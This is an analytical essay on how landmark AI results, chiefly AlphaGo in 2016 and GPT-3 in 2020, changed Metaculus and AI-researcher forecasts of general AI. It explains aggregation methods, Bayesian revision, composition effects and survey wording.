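# Do landmark AI demonstrations move expert and crowd forecasts, and by how much

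## How AI forecasts are collected and how a revision is measured

AI forecasts estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or how well they will score on a test by a certain date. Governments and companies plan around these forecasts, which have little track record so far. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organization RAND, calls the field's infrastructure immature, partly because it lacks resolved forecasts that could be used to check forecasters' accuracy.

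A landmark demonstration is a public result that observers see as a marked advance in what AI can do, such as a program beating a champion at Go or a model proving a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Forecasts of later progress often change after such a result. A forecast revision is the difference between two answers to the same forecasting question at different times. The two answers can be hard to compare because the wording may have changed slightly, different people may be answering, and time has passed, which matters more than one might expect.

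AI forecasts are usually reported as a median date. A forecaster who gives general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 has a median date of 2040. This is a weaker claim than predicting that it will arrive in 2040, since the same forecaster might put a quarter of the probability before 2032 and another quarter after 2070.

### Platforms, surveys and panels

Much of the evidence on revisions comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it at any time until the question closes. Forecasters state their probabilities directly instead of buying and selling shares, as people do on a prediction market. For a question about a date, each forecaster draws a curve that spreads probability over the possible dates.

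Metaculus then combines the curves into a "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. It keeps only the latest forecast from each person, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. On a question with 1,900 forecasters, the newest sixty or so forecasts carry half of the total weight. A few dozen people updating their forecasts can therefore shift the published date in an afternoon, even if nobody else does.

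In a survey, a research team writes to several hundred or several thousand AI researchers, collects their answers over a few weeks, and repeats the process some years later with a new sample. The typical question is how likely some milestone is within 10, 20 or 40 years. To get a median date from these three probabilities, the team fits a curve to each person's answers and combines the curves. AI Impacts, the research group that has run the best-known series of these surveys, uses gamma curves.

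Forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys also depend heavily on how a milestone is defined. The surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which every occupation could be fully automated. Although these milestones sound similar, the median date in the 2023 survey was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Sarma and colleagues add that different ways of framing the question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. A five-year revision between two surveys with different wording could therefore easily be due to the wording alone.

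A matched panel is a survey that puts the same question to the same people again. It is the only one of these designs in which a change in the results must come from people changing their answers, rather than from different people responding. Matched panels are rare and usually small. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compared researchers' forecasts from 2016 with those from a 2019 survey and found no significant difference between the two groups. But the 49 people who had answered the same version of the question in both years forecast later dates in 2019. The panel therefore suggests a revision that the group comparison did not detect, although 49 people is a small sample, and people who answer a second survey may not be typical of those who answered the first.

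### What Metaculus counts as general AI

Two long-running Metaculus questions serve as the nearest thing to a continuous record of opinion on general AI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier criteria, and this is the "weak" question. It needs a single system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- pass a Turing test of the sort that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges chat with a hidden partner by text and try to tell whether it is human
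- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd problems, which turn on working out from common sense what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms on less than 100 hours' worth of play

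Forecasting on the "strong" question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in August of the same year. Manifold's prediction-market copy, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gives the full criteria. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to unmask it. It must direct a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions. It must average 90% on a broad question-and-answer test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with no subject below 75%, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. Both questions require a unified system that could, for example, explain its own reasoning on a test item, so a combination of four specialized programs would not qualify.

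These details affect how much a demonstration should move the forecast date. The strong question can resolve on a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers, or the vote of a small committee, but all three require the model car task. An impressive mathematical proof shows nothing directly about robot hands, so it can bring the date forward only through what it suggests about the general pace of AI. On the weak question, a model that aces the SAT after training on hundreds of SAT papers has not met the criterion. A date on either question is a forecast of when a specific set of tasks will all be complete, so it depends on the slowest one.

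### How far evidence should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size a revision should have if the forecaster writes down some probabilities beforehand. Suppose a forecaster considers two hypotheses, fast progress and slow progress, and gives fast progress a 30% probability. The forecaster thinks a particular demonstration has an 80% chance of happening this year if progress is fast and a 40% chance if progress is slow.

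Suppose it happens. There were two ways for that to come about. Progress was fast and the demonstration came (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24), or progress was slow and it came anyway (0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28). Fast progress accounts for 0.24 of the total of 0.52, so its new probability is

0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 46%.

Suppose instead that the year ends without it. The two ways are now 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and fast progress falls to

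0.06 / 0.48 = 12.5%.

Before the year began, the forecaster gave the demonstration a 52% chance. The average of the two possible revised forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 0.52 × 46.2% + 0.48 × 12.5%, or 24% + 6%, which equals the original 30%. The forecaster therefore cannot expect, on average, to become more confident in fast progress, and anyone who does expect it should raise the 30% now. A forecaster who moves up when demonstrations arrive must also move down when they don't, which is easy to forget because a demonstration that did not happen makes no news.

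The size of the revision depends on the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Here it is 0.8 to 0.4, or 2. Multiplying the original odds of 3 to 7 by 2 gives 6 to 7, which is the same 46%. If the demonstration had been equally likely under both hypotheses, the ratio would be 1 and the forecast should stay at 30%. For example, a result with a 5% chance under both fast and slow progress would surprise the forecaster but should not change the forecast.

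The less surprising a demonstration is, the less it can raise a forecast. The new probability of fast progress can never exceed the old one divided by the probability the forecaster had given to the demonstration. A forecaster who gave fast progress a 30% chance and the demonstration a 90% chance can rise to 33% at most. A revision is therefore hard to judge without knowing what the forecaster expected beforehand, and few forecasters write that down.

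To convert these probabilities into a median date, suppose that general AI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived if progress is fast, and a 2% chance if progress is slow. If fast progress has a 30% probability, the median is about 20 years away. At 46% it is a little under 15 years away, and at 12.5% about 28. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 2, which is fairly weak, is enough to raise the probability from 30% to 46% and bring the median forward by more than five years, so a large jump in a median date does not prove overreaction. The balance of the probabilities also does not carry over exactly to dates. The average of the two new medians, weighted as before, is about 21 years rather than 20, and a test of whether forecasters overreact has to account for this difference.

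### When an unchanged date is a change

A forecaster's median date can also move just because time passes, even if their beliefs stay the same. If a forecaster gives general AI a constant 5% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived, the probability that it is still absent after 14 years is 0.95¹⁴, or just under one half, so the median is about 14 years away. In 2026 this forecaster names 2040. After a year with no general AI and no news, the median is still about 14 years away, so the forecaster names 2041. The date keeps slipping by a year for every such year that passes.

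If the same forecaster keeps naming 2040 as the median date, then by 2036 that date is only four years away, which corresponds to a chance of about 16% a year. The annual chance has tripled, but a chart of the median date would show a flat line.

When a question has a fixed deadline, a correct forecast can fall steadily as the deadline approaches, so a run of falls is not evidence that forecasters are slow to update. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, an analysis of how the platform's forecasts move, gave the example of rolling a ten-sided die once a day and asking whether a zero will come up within ten days. The probability starts at about 65% and, if no zero appears, falls every day, to 41% after five days and 10% after nine.

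Few people believe the event has the same chance of happening each year, so how fast their median date should move later depends on how they spread probability across the years. Someone who is sure the event will come in the early 2040s learns almost nothing when it doesn't happen in 2027. For any forecaster, time passing without the event can move the median date later or leave it unchanged, but can never move it earlier.

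Forecasts on the Metaculus question about weak general AI come close to the constant-chance pattern. The median date was 11 December 2026 around the end of 2024, 17 October 2027 in late October 2025, and 23 June 2028 in a 2026 reading. Each time, the median was roughly two years away. It moved about ten months later between the first two readings, but about ten months had also passed, so it would have been misleading to report that forecasters had grown ten months more pessimistic.

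The strong question shows the opposite case, in which the forecast was revised but its median date barely changed. Around early 2025 the median was 4 April 2030, with a quarter of the probability before 10 October 2026 and a quarter after 18 April 2038. In November 2026 or soon after, Metaculus showed a median of 15 April 2030, only eleven days later. By then the event had failed to occur in the period that held the first quarter of the old probability. Someone who updated the old forecast on that fact alone would split the remaining 75% in half, so the new median would fall where the old curve reached 25% + 37.5% = 62.5%. That is midway in probability between the old median and the old upper quartile, somewhere around 2033 or 2034. Against that baseline, the forecast had moved three or four years earlier. The median had also moved in between, and stood at June 2033 in October 2025. The estimate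 is rough because the calculation treats the crowd as if it were one person.

### What can pass for a reaction

A forecast date may jump in the week after a demonstration for reasons that have little to do with how people interpreted it. The most troublesome is the composition effect, when a group's forecast changes because different people are answering. Suppose ten people forecast 2050, then fifteen newcomers join and forecast 2030. The unweighted median falls by twenty years even though none of the original ten changed their forecast.

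Economists have had the same problem with their own surveys. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011), in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, warned against reading changes in an aggregate as changes in expectations when the panel's membership varies. They recommended following individual forecasters or, where an aggregate is needed for simplicity, a sub-panel with fixed members. Few accounts of Metaculus do either. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the date on the weak question had moved from about 2050 in early 2020 to January 2026. Over the same period, the number of forecasters had grown from about 20 to 747, so most of the people behind the 2026 date had no earlier forecast on Metaculus to revise. The original forecasters may well have been moving toward the newcomers' views, but the two published medians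 are not enough to tell. A demonstration makes revisions even harder to measure because the publicity that might change forecasters' minds also attracts new forecasters, and the people it impressed most are probably the most likely to join.

Different crowds answer different questions, even on the same platform. At one point in 2026, the Metaculus medians were September 2027 for weak general AI and November 2030 for strong general AI, a system that can pass exams and build a model car. The gap between them was 38 months. On a third question, the median time from weak general AI to the first superintelligent AI was 28 months, which would put superintelligence about ten months before strong general AI. This is not a strict contradiction, because the gap between two medians need not equal the median gap. But the third question had 357 forecasters and the strong general AI question had 1,900,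 so it would be a mistake to read the three numbers as a single forecaster's view.

Stale forecasts are old predictions that still count in the aggregate although the forecasters have not revisited them. They distort in the other direction, because they can make one sharp revision look like a slow slide. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested this mechanism for a wartime question whose probability fell almost every day. In his account, many people had entered 80%, events then made about 10% sensible, and the average fell slowly as new forecasters arrived. If so, a slide that lasts for weeks after a demonstration may be a single reaction that reaches the average gradually.

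To limit stale forecasts, Metaculus added a button, announced in *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*, that lets people renew a forecast they still hold so that it counts as recent. Another feature automatically withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime, unless the forecaster renews it or has changed the setting. On a one-year question, this removes old forecasts after about five weeks. But the weak AGI question opened in January 2020 and closes in 2200, so by default a forecast from early 2020 would stand for about 18 years, until 2038. The AGI questions therefore rely on recency weighting to reduce the influence of old forecasts. This seems to work reasonably well where many people are active. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* analyzed about 1,000 yes-or-no questions and found that a rise one day tended to be followed by a fall the next, whereas slow updating would produce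 successive moves in the same direction. Only the questions with the most forecasters showed a slight tendency for moves to continue, and it disappeared within two days. The result applies only loosely to the AGI questions, which take dates as answers and stay open for generations.

A change in a question's wording can look like a revision even when forecasters' views have not changed. Metaculus strongly discourages edits once a question is open, but its administrators may still issue clarifications. The risk is greater in surveys, because each round uses a new questionnaire. *Forecasting AI Progress*, though careful, compared a 2016 question about "high-level" machine intelligence with a 2019 question about "human-level" machine intelligence, which was defined differently. Results are also ambiguous when a survey asks about the next 10, 20 and 40 years. If a respondent gives the same three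 probabilities three years after the first survey, the forecast time remaining until the milestone is unchanged, but the forecast date is three years later. An analyst could report either no change or a three-year delay.

AI results arrive in clusters, so a forecast that moves over several months has many possible causes. In March 2023, Chris_Leong (2023) drew attention to how near the forecast dates had come in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, and readers tried to explain the fall on the strong AGI question. The commenter gwern saw a break around December 2021 and was puzzled, because the obvious candidates, five well-known models including PaLM and DALL-E 2, dated from February 2022 or later. Another reader, dsj, thought the data too noisy to pin the break to any month. One reader fitted a straight line to the whole record and found that the forecast date moved 5.5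 years closer per calendar year, while a line fitted from the start of 2022 gave 16 years. Extended forward, the two lines put general AI in October 2025 and on 31 October 2023, respectively. The measured rate of revision depends heavily on the start date chosen, and it is tempting to choose the date of the demonstration.

Measuring how a landmark demonstration changed forecasts involves five questions. How far did the forecast move from where the passage of time alone would have put it? Did it move within days, or over months that also brought other news? Did the same people answer before and after? Was the revision still there a year later? How does the revision compare with what AI systems later did? The last comparison needs care because a forecaster can revise by the right amount and still see events go the other way. For example, a forecaster who puts fast progress at 46% still considers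 slow progress more likely. A single case therefore can't show overreaction, and the evidence has to come from many cases.

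## AlphaGo, 2016

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the previous decade's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) says the win came a decade earlier than many had predicted. Enough old forecasts of computer Go survive to check this claim, but there is much less evidence on whether the match changed anyone's mind about AI in general.

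### Who said ten years

The best-known source of the ten-year figure is Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs before AlphaGo. In 2014 a reporter asked him when a machine would beat a professional without a handicap of extra stones at the start. He said maybe ten years, but added that he didn't like making predictions. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published the same year, said that Go programs had been improving by about one dan (one rank) a year and at that rate might beat the world champion in about a decade. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, had given much the same estimate as Coulom in 2007. Hsu was about right, but experts were wrong to still put success ten years away in 2014.

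Other specialists gave no date. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), two of whom worked on the Go program Fuego at the University of Alberta, expected programs to match the best humans "eventually" and noted that progress had slowed over the past few years. They explained that a Go player can have more than 250 possible moves each turn, compared with roughly 40 in chess, so a program cannot search far ahead. It is also very hard to tell by formula who is winning halfway through a game. The best programs instead played out many games of random moves from the current position, counted how often each first move led to a win, and spent more of their search on the promising ones. Given a head start of four stones, Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with this method.

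None of these people stated a probability, so it is hard to say how wrong they were. If Coulom's "maybe ten years" meant a median of ten years with a constant chance each year, it implied about a 13% chance of success within two years. On that reading, AlphaGo was a surprise to him but not an extraordinary one.

### From Fan Hui to Lee Sedol

In late January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. They had played the previous October, but DeepMind had kept the result quiet. DeepMind also challenged Lee Sedol to play AlphaGo in March.

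The Metaculus question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) opened on 22 December, after AlphaGo had played Fan Hui but before the result was announced. According to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the forecast rose from 30% before the Fan Hui result to 90% after it. That is a change in odds from 3:7 to 9:1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 21. The question closed on 1 March with 131 forecasters. Some of them probably joined because of the news, so part of the rise may come from new forecasters rather than from existing ones changing their minds.

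Even before the jump, when nobody outside DeepMind was supposed to know that a program had beaten a professional, the Metaculus crowd's 30% forecast implied that such a win would come far sooner than specialists had expected in 2014. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance every year has a median of about two years, not ten. The two forecasts are not quite about the same event, however, because a professional of Fan Hui's rank is a much easier opponent than a world champion.

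Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, had 571 people forecast the match itself in *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016). The crowd gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning on 8 March, the day before the first game, and its forecast had been fairly steady since early February. Metaculus was at 64%. The Good Judgment Open page now shows a final forecast of 98%, but forecasting closed on 12 March, when AlphaGo was already two games up.

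Some of the forecasters with the best records were much more doubtful. One "superforecaster", a title for top performers in forecasting tournaments, gave AlphaGo a 10% chance and later lowered it to 5%. On Good Judgment Open, this forecaster mainly cited the gap between Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, and Lee, a 9-dan. Chess computers had taken nine years to go from first beating an International Master to beating the world champion, while AlphaGo had five months between its matches against Fan and Lee. Another user replied that DeepMind had chosen the date itself and offered a million-dollar prize, which would be odd if it expected to lose. The superforecaster did not want to read too much into that. In hindsight, DeepMind's choice of date and its prize offer were the better evidence, because only DeepMind knew how much AlphaGo had improved since October.

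A second superforecaster on Good Judgment Open forecast 8%, knowing that most forecasts pointed the other way. When pressed about betting, this person conceded that the site is technically a game and that part of the 8% was "playing the game", which shows that public forecasts do not always match what forecasters believe.

Go players mostly backed Lee, and *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* records that Lee himself predicted a landslide win. In the Go forum thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, CutFirstThinkLater slightly favored Lee but thought the professionals were underrating AlphaGo because they judged it by the October games and by older programs. The poster expected a lopsided score whoever won, reasoning that top humans cluster near a biological limit and that there was no reason for a machine's strength to fall in the same narrow band. When the first game ended, the thread's poll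 had 28 votes for a 5–0 win by Lee and 17 for an AlphaGo win by any margin. BitBet, a bitcoin betting site with a poor reputation for paying out, was offering about even odds.

The poll's final tally also overstates how well Go players predicted the result. After the match, Uberdude congratulated the seven people in the thread who had picked 4–1 to AlphaGo (Uberdude, pookpooi and Lucian, 2016). The tally now has twelve votes for that score, so five were apparently added after the result was known.

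Opinion moved very fast during the match, but the speed of the revision is no sign of overreaction. The Metaculus crowd had given Lee a 36% chance of winning the match. With AlphaGo two games up, forecasters on *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* gave him a 25% chance, and he won the fourth game. Suppose a forecaster starts out 65% sure that AlphaGo is clearly stronger than Lee and wins 90% of games, and otherwise thinks it is clearly weaker and wins 10%. AlphaGo's chance of winning the match is then also about 65%. Two straight wins are 81 times as probable if AlphaGo is stronger (0.81 against 0.01), so after them the forecaster is more than 99% sure that it is. Lee's chance of taking at least one of the next three games is then about 28%, and AlphaGo's chance of winning the match is over 99%. These inputs are invented, but the outputs are close to the 25%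 and 98% that the two crowds reached.

### Was AlphaGo ahead of the trend?

Among amateurs, one dan is worth about one handicap stone. At a dan a year, a program that needed four stones against a top professional in 2014 would have caught up around 2018. Bostrom got a decade from the same rate, presumably because he assumed a wider gap. AlphaGo was therefore between two and eight years ahead of the trend, depending on how far behind the programs of 2014 were. The trend is rough, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites a warning from David Fotland, a veteran Go programmer, that the early data are poor because programs seldom played in human tournaments and so had no ratings.

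Part of the lead came from spending. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* lists the causes of earlier progress, including the random-playout search of 2006, which could use more processors, and the neural networks that programmers began trying late in 2014. It also lists money from large corporations, which began openly in early 2016 and probably earlier in private. By its account, an individual could hire a thousand processors for a couple of hours. AlphaGo reportedly played Lee on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Because a trend based on the work of academics and hobbyists doesn't account for corporate spending, a forecaster who knew that Google had taken up the problem had good reason to expect faster progress.

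Hardware is only part of the explanation. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo's networks, without any search, played about as well as programs that simulated thousands of random games. *AlphaGo tutorial slides* describe how DeepMind trained a "value network" to judge who is winning from the position alone. The training took a week on 50 graphics processors and used 30 million games that AlphaGo had played against itself. The slides call the result the first strong evaluation function for Go, something people had thought impossible. Schaeffer and colleagues had recommended skipping that step. So the method could reasonably have surprised even someone who had foreseen the money. The method matters for AI in general because a way of learning judgments that nobody can write down might carry over to many other tasks, whereas money spent on one board game is weak evidence about them.

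### What AI researchers said about general AI

Surveys of AI researchers are the natural place to look for such an effect. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and found a combined median date of 2040 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The next large survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), collected answers from 352 researchers between 3 May and 28 June 2016, starting seven weeks after the last game of the AlphaGo match. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by about 2061.

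Researchers' forecasts for HLMI were 21 years later in the 2016 survey, after AlphaGo, than in Müller and Bostrom's survey before it. This difference doesn't show that the match lengthened timelines, partly because the surveys defined HLMI differently. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, while the 2016 survey used the stricter AI Impacts definition, which covers every task. Grace and colleagues point out that earlier surveys with easier definitions should give earlier dates. In their own survey, respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and of full automation of labor within 122 years.

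The samples also differed. Müller and Bostrom got 170 responses from 549 invitations, and 72 of these came from people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, a community committed to that goal. The median for those 72 was 2040, compared with 2048 to 2050 in the other three groups. The group most like the 2016 sample is probably the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors. Their median was 2050, and using that figure alone halves the gap between the surveys. The 2016 survey went to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and its respondents disagreed widely by region. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America.

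The form of the question also pushed the 2016 date later. Müller and Bostrom gave respondents probabilities and asked for the matching years. Grace and colleagues did the same with some respondents, but gave others years and asked for probabilities, which tends to produce later dates. Because so many differences between the surveys pushed the date later, AlphaGo could have made researchers' forecasts several years earlier and the published median would still have moved later.

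The 2016 survey included one question about Go, on when a program would beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. For comparison, the question noted that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. The median answer from 42 researchers was 17.6 years, or about 2034. The forecasts in the same survey were 6 years for beating the best humans at the video game *StarCraft 2* and 8.8 years for beating professional testers at all Atari games. These researchers therefore thought AlphaGo had left a large part of the problem unsolved, but no one had asked them before the match, so it is unknown whether they already thought so.

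### The same researchers in 2019

The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*, with its matched panel of 49 people from 2016, came closest to following individuals.

| Survey | Respondents | What machines must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170, from four groups | most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
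| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019, new respondents | 289 | over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019, matched panel | 49 | same as in 2016 | 2076 |

The panel's median in 2016 was 2062, so its date moved 14 years later in a little over three years. The passage of time alone could account for about three of those years. The rest may be noise, since the main tests found no significant change. A separate test found a significant change among people who gave probabilities for fixed years (p = 0.03) but not among people who gave years for fixed probabilities (p = 0.86). The one low p-value is weak evidence because several tests were run.

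The comparison between the full groups is not much firmer, because the 2016 date depends on how an analyst combines the answers. A different method moved that date from 2061 to 2058 using the same answers. The choice of method matters far more for some milestones. The 2016 median for Atari was about 2025 as first published and late 2033 when the same answers were reanalyzed. DeepMind reached a similar Atari benchmark in March 2020, before either date.

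The new respondents in 2019 gave earlier dates than the 2016 group for 13 of 18 milestones, even though the 2019 wording was stricter and required someone to have achieved the milestone publicly. Their date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller was 25 years earlier. Their date for general AI, however, was almost the same as the 2016 group's. Within the 2019 group, expecting milestones early did not correlate significantly with expecting HLMI early. If researchers do not connect the two, a landmark demonstration can easily change their forecast for the next benchmark without changing their date for general AI. This evidence is only indirect, since a correlation between people does not show how any one of them would react to news.

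None of this measures AlphaGo's effect on forecasts of general AI. The 49 panel members first answered in May or June 2016, after the match. If the match had brought their dates forward, their first forecast of 2062 already included that effect, and the later move to 2076 could be the effect wearing off. The move could equally reflect disappointment about something else, or chance. The 2016 survey does show that researchers still put HLMI several decades away after AlphaGo, but before the match they might have said 40 years, or 60. AI Impacts kept the 2016 definitions for its 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the 2016 answers are a useful baseline for later changes, but there is no such baseline from before the match. Asking a few hundred researchers the same question in December 2015 and again in April 2016 would have given us a much better idea of AlphaGo's effect.

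## GPT-3 in 2020 and the reversal of 2021

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. OpenAI described it in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which was more than a hundred times as many as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2. To get an earlier language model to do a new task well, developers usually had to collect a large set of examples and train the model further on them. With GPT-3, they could type an instruction and a few examples into the prompt, without further training. Used this way, GPT-3 came close to the best specially trained systems on some tests but struggled on others. OpenAI gave selected users access from June 2020, and by mid-July they were posting demonstrations, such as a tool that turned a description of a web page's layout into working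 code. OpenAI removed the waiting list for access in November 2021.

By the time of GPT-3, Metaculus had a running forecast of general AI, which nobody was keeping when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. Its median date fell from about 2050 to 2032 during 2020, then rose to 2047 by October 2021. If GPT-3 caused the fall, forecasters reversed most of it within little more than a year.

### Which question moved, and from where

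These numbers come from the weak question, which forum posts usually call "the AGI question". Anthony opened it on 18 January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. The strong question opened that August, so it has no forecast from before GPT-3. A chart in ARK Invest's *AI Is Accelerating Faster Than Forecasters Anticipated* (2024) shows a "pre GPT-3 average" of 80 years next to a description of the strong question's criteria, but that figure must come from somewhere else.

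People read the 2020 and 2021 figures off the graph. The first reading comes from The Decoder. Those for August 2020, November 2020 and October 2021 come from commenters on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), and the one for January 2021 comes from a question put to the forecaster Ajeya Cotra in her *AMA* (2021), an online question-and-answer session. The last column converts each median into the constant yearly chance that would produce it.

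| Reading | Median date | Years away | Equivalent chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | 30 | 2.3% |
| August 2020 | 2032 | 12 | 5.6% |
| November 2020 | 2032 | 12 | 5.6% |
| January 2021 | 2035 | 14 | 4.8% |
| October 2021 | 2047 | 26 | 2.6% |

One commenter put the low point in August 2020, and another cited 2032 as the forecast in November. Both can be right if the median stayed there for three months or dipped twice. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), remembered the 2020 level as 2033, close to the 2032 figure. Some later summaries omit both the 2020 low and the climb that followed. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe Metaculus as going from 50 years away in 2020 to under ten by 2025.

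The starting point, in early 2020, is the weakest part of this record. It rests on only about 20 forecasters, and the newest five carried just over half the weight. The record also has no reading between then and August, so some of the fall may have come before GPT-3.

Forecasters also had a good reason to lower their estimates early on. *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), the question's original text, opens with two surveys of AI researchers, one of which gave a range from 2040 to well past 2100. The first forecasts probably started from dates like these. But the surveys asked about machines that could do most or all human jobs, while the weak question requires only four much narrower tasks. Anyone who noticed the difference should have moved to an earlier date even without news from OpenAI.

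GPT-3 was still relevant to the question because two of the question's four tasks involve language, where GPT-3 had just made a large advance. The paper and the demonstrations probably brought the date forward, but it is unclear how many of the 18 years they account for.

### Why the date moved back

The commenter Greg_Colbourn wondered in April 2022 whether the date had moved later because OpenAI had not announced a GPT-4. The two hypotheses used earlier, a 10% yearly chance of general AI if progress is fast and 2% if it is slow, give a rough idea of how much this could explain. A median 12 years away implies a 57% probability of fast progress, and a median 26 years away implies 17%. Lowering the probability from 57% to 17% requires evidence about six times as probable under slow progress as under fast.

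Suppose a forecaster had thought a major successor to GPT-3 was 80% likely by October 2021 if progress was fast and 40% likely if it was slow. The absence of a successor is then three times as probable under slow progress (0.6 against 0.2), so the probability of fast progress drops to about 30% and the median moves to about 2042. With these numbers, which are invented but not unreasonable, the missing successor accounts for ten of the fifteen years. It would account for all fifteen only if the forecaster had been 90% sure of a successor under fast progress.

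A forecaster who reasoned this way would have had to ignore much of what else happened in 2021. In the discussion under Chris_Leong's post, gwern recalled that the year had gone as expected by people who thought larger models would keep improving, and cited "tons of important DL research". OpenAI also announced DALL-E, which generates images from written descriptions, in January 2021. Alexander later ranked it with GPT-3, and at least as high as the results that made the Metaculus date fall sharply in April 2022. Yet in the nine months after DALL-E was announced, the median date moved twelve years further into the future.

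New forecasters could have produced the same climb without anyone changing their mind. In April 2022, AllAmericanBreakfast noted that 60 people had joined the question within a few days, an increase of about 20%, so it had roughly 300 forecasters before then. If the first 280 newcomers arrived at a steady rate, about 150 of them joined between August 2020 and October 2021. By October 2021, the newest twenty or so forecasts carried half the weight. In the summer of 2020, GPT-3's publicity probably attracted the people it impressed most, and those who joined later for other reasons may well have had more ordinary views.

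A third possibility is that forecasters overreacted in 2020 and later corrected themselves. This fits the record, although the low lasted from August to November, which is rather long for a brief overreaction. It is also hard to distinguish from the first explanation, because a forecaster who returns to the same date, 2047, after a year without GPT-4 may be either correcting a mistake or responding sensibly to new evidence.

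The last possible explanation is that people reread the criteria, but this should usually have moved their forecasts *earlier*, because the listed tasks are easier than the question's name makes them sound. Many people had not read the criteria closely the first time. MaxRa, who asked Cotra about the median of 2035, described the question as being about "fully general AI". When another user, Linch, replied with the list of tasks, MaxRa admitted to not having read it carefully, and Linch added that others had made the same mistake. Cotra thought 2035 was a reasonable median for the question as written and said her own best guess might be sooner.

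Rereading the weak question could lead a forecaster who had been thinking mainly about language to choose a later date. The question requires the same system to master an Atari game as well, and GPT-3 did not play video games. A laboratory might have no interest in building such a system even when it could. But the strong question includes no Atari game, and according to gwern its date also drifted later through all of 2021, so the fine print of the weak question can't be the whole explanation.

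The published medians do not separate the other three explanations, so it is still a guess to say that the several hundred forecasters on Metaculus changed their minds about GPT-3. To find out, someone would have to follow only the people who had forecast by August 2020. If their dates stayed near 2032, the climb came from newcomers. If their dates moved back to 2047, the cause could be either a missing successor or second thoughts, and the comments they left with their forecasts would be the best evidence of which it was.

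### Forecasters who wrote their dates down

Tracking individual forecasters avoids the problem of newcomers. In September 2020, Cotra, then at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, published a draft report on when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using the human brain and other biological quantities as guides, then projected when someone could afford that much, given trends in algorithms, hardware prices and spending.

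Cotra wrote most of the forecast between May 2019 and July 2020, so it already took GPT-3 into account. Cotra later recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that it gave about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. In early 2021 Cotra's spoken forecast was 12–15% by 2036 with a median of 2055. This five-year shift in the median is a third the size of the Metaculus shift and is probably noise, since Cotra has said that the numbers varied a good deal depending on the day and the framing.

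When asked in February 2021 what had caused the biggest changes in these views, Cotra listed a 2016 blog post, conversations with technical advisers, a closer look at their arguments, and comments on a draft. The list included no AI system, though GPT-3 was well known by then.

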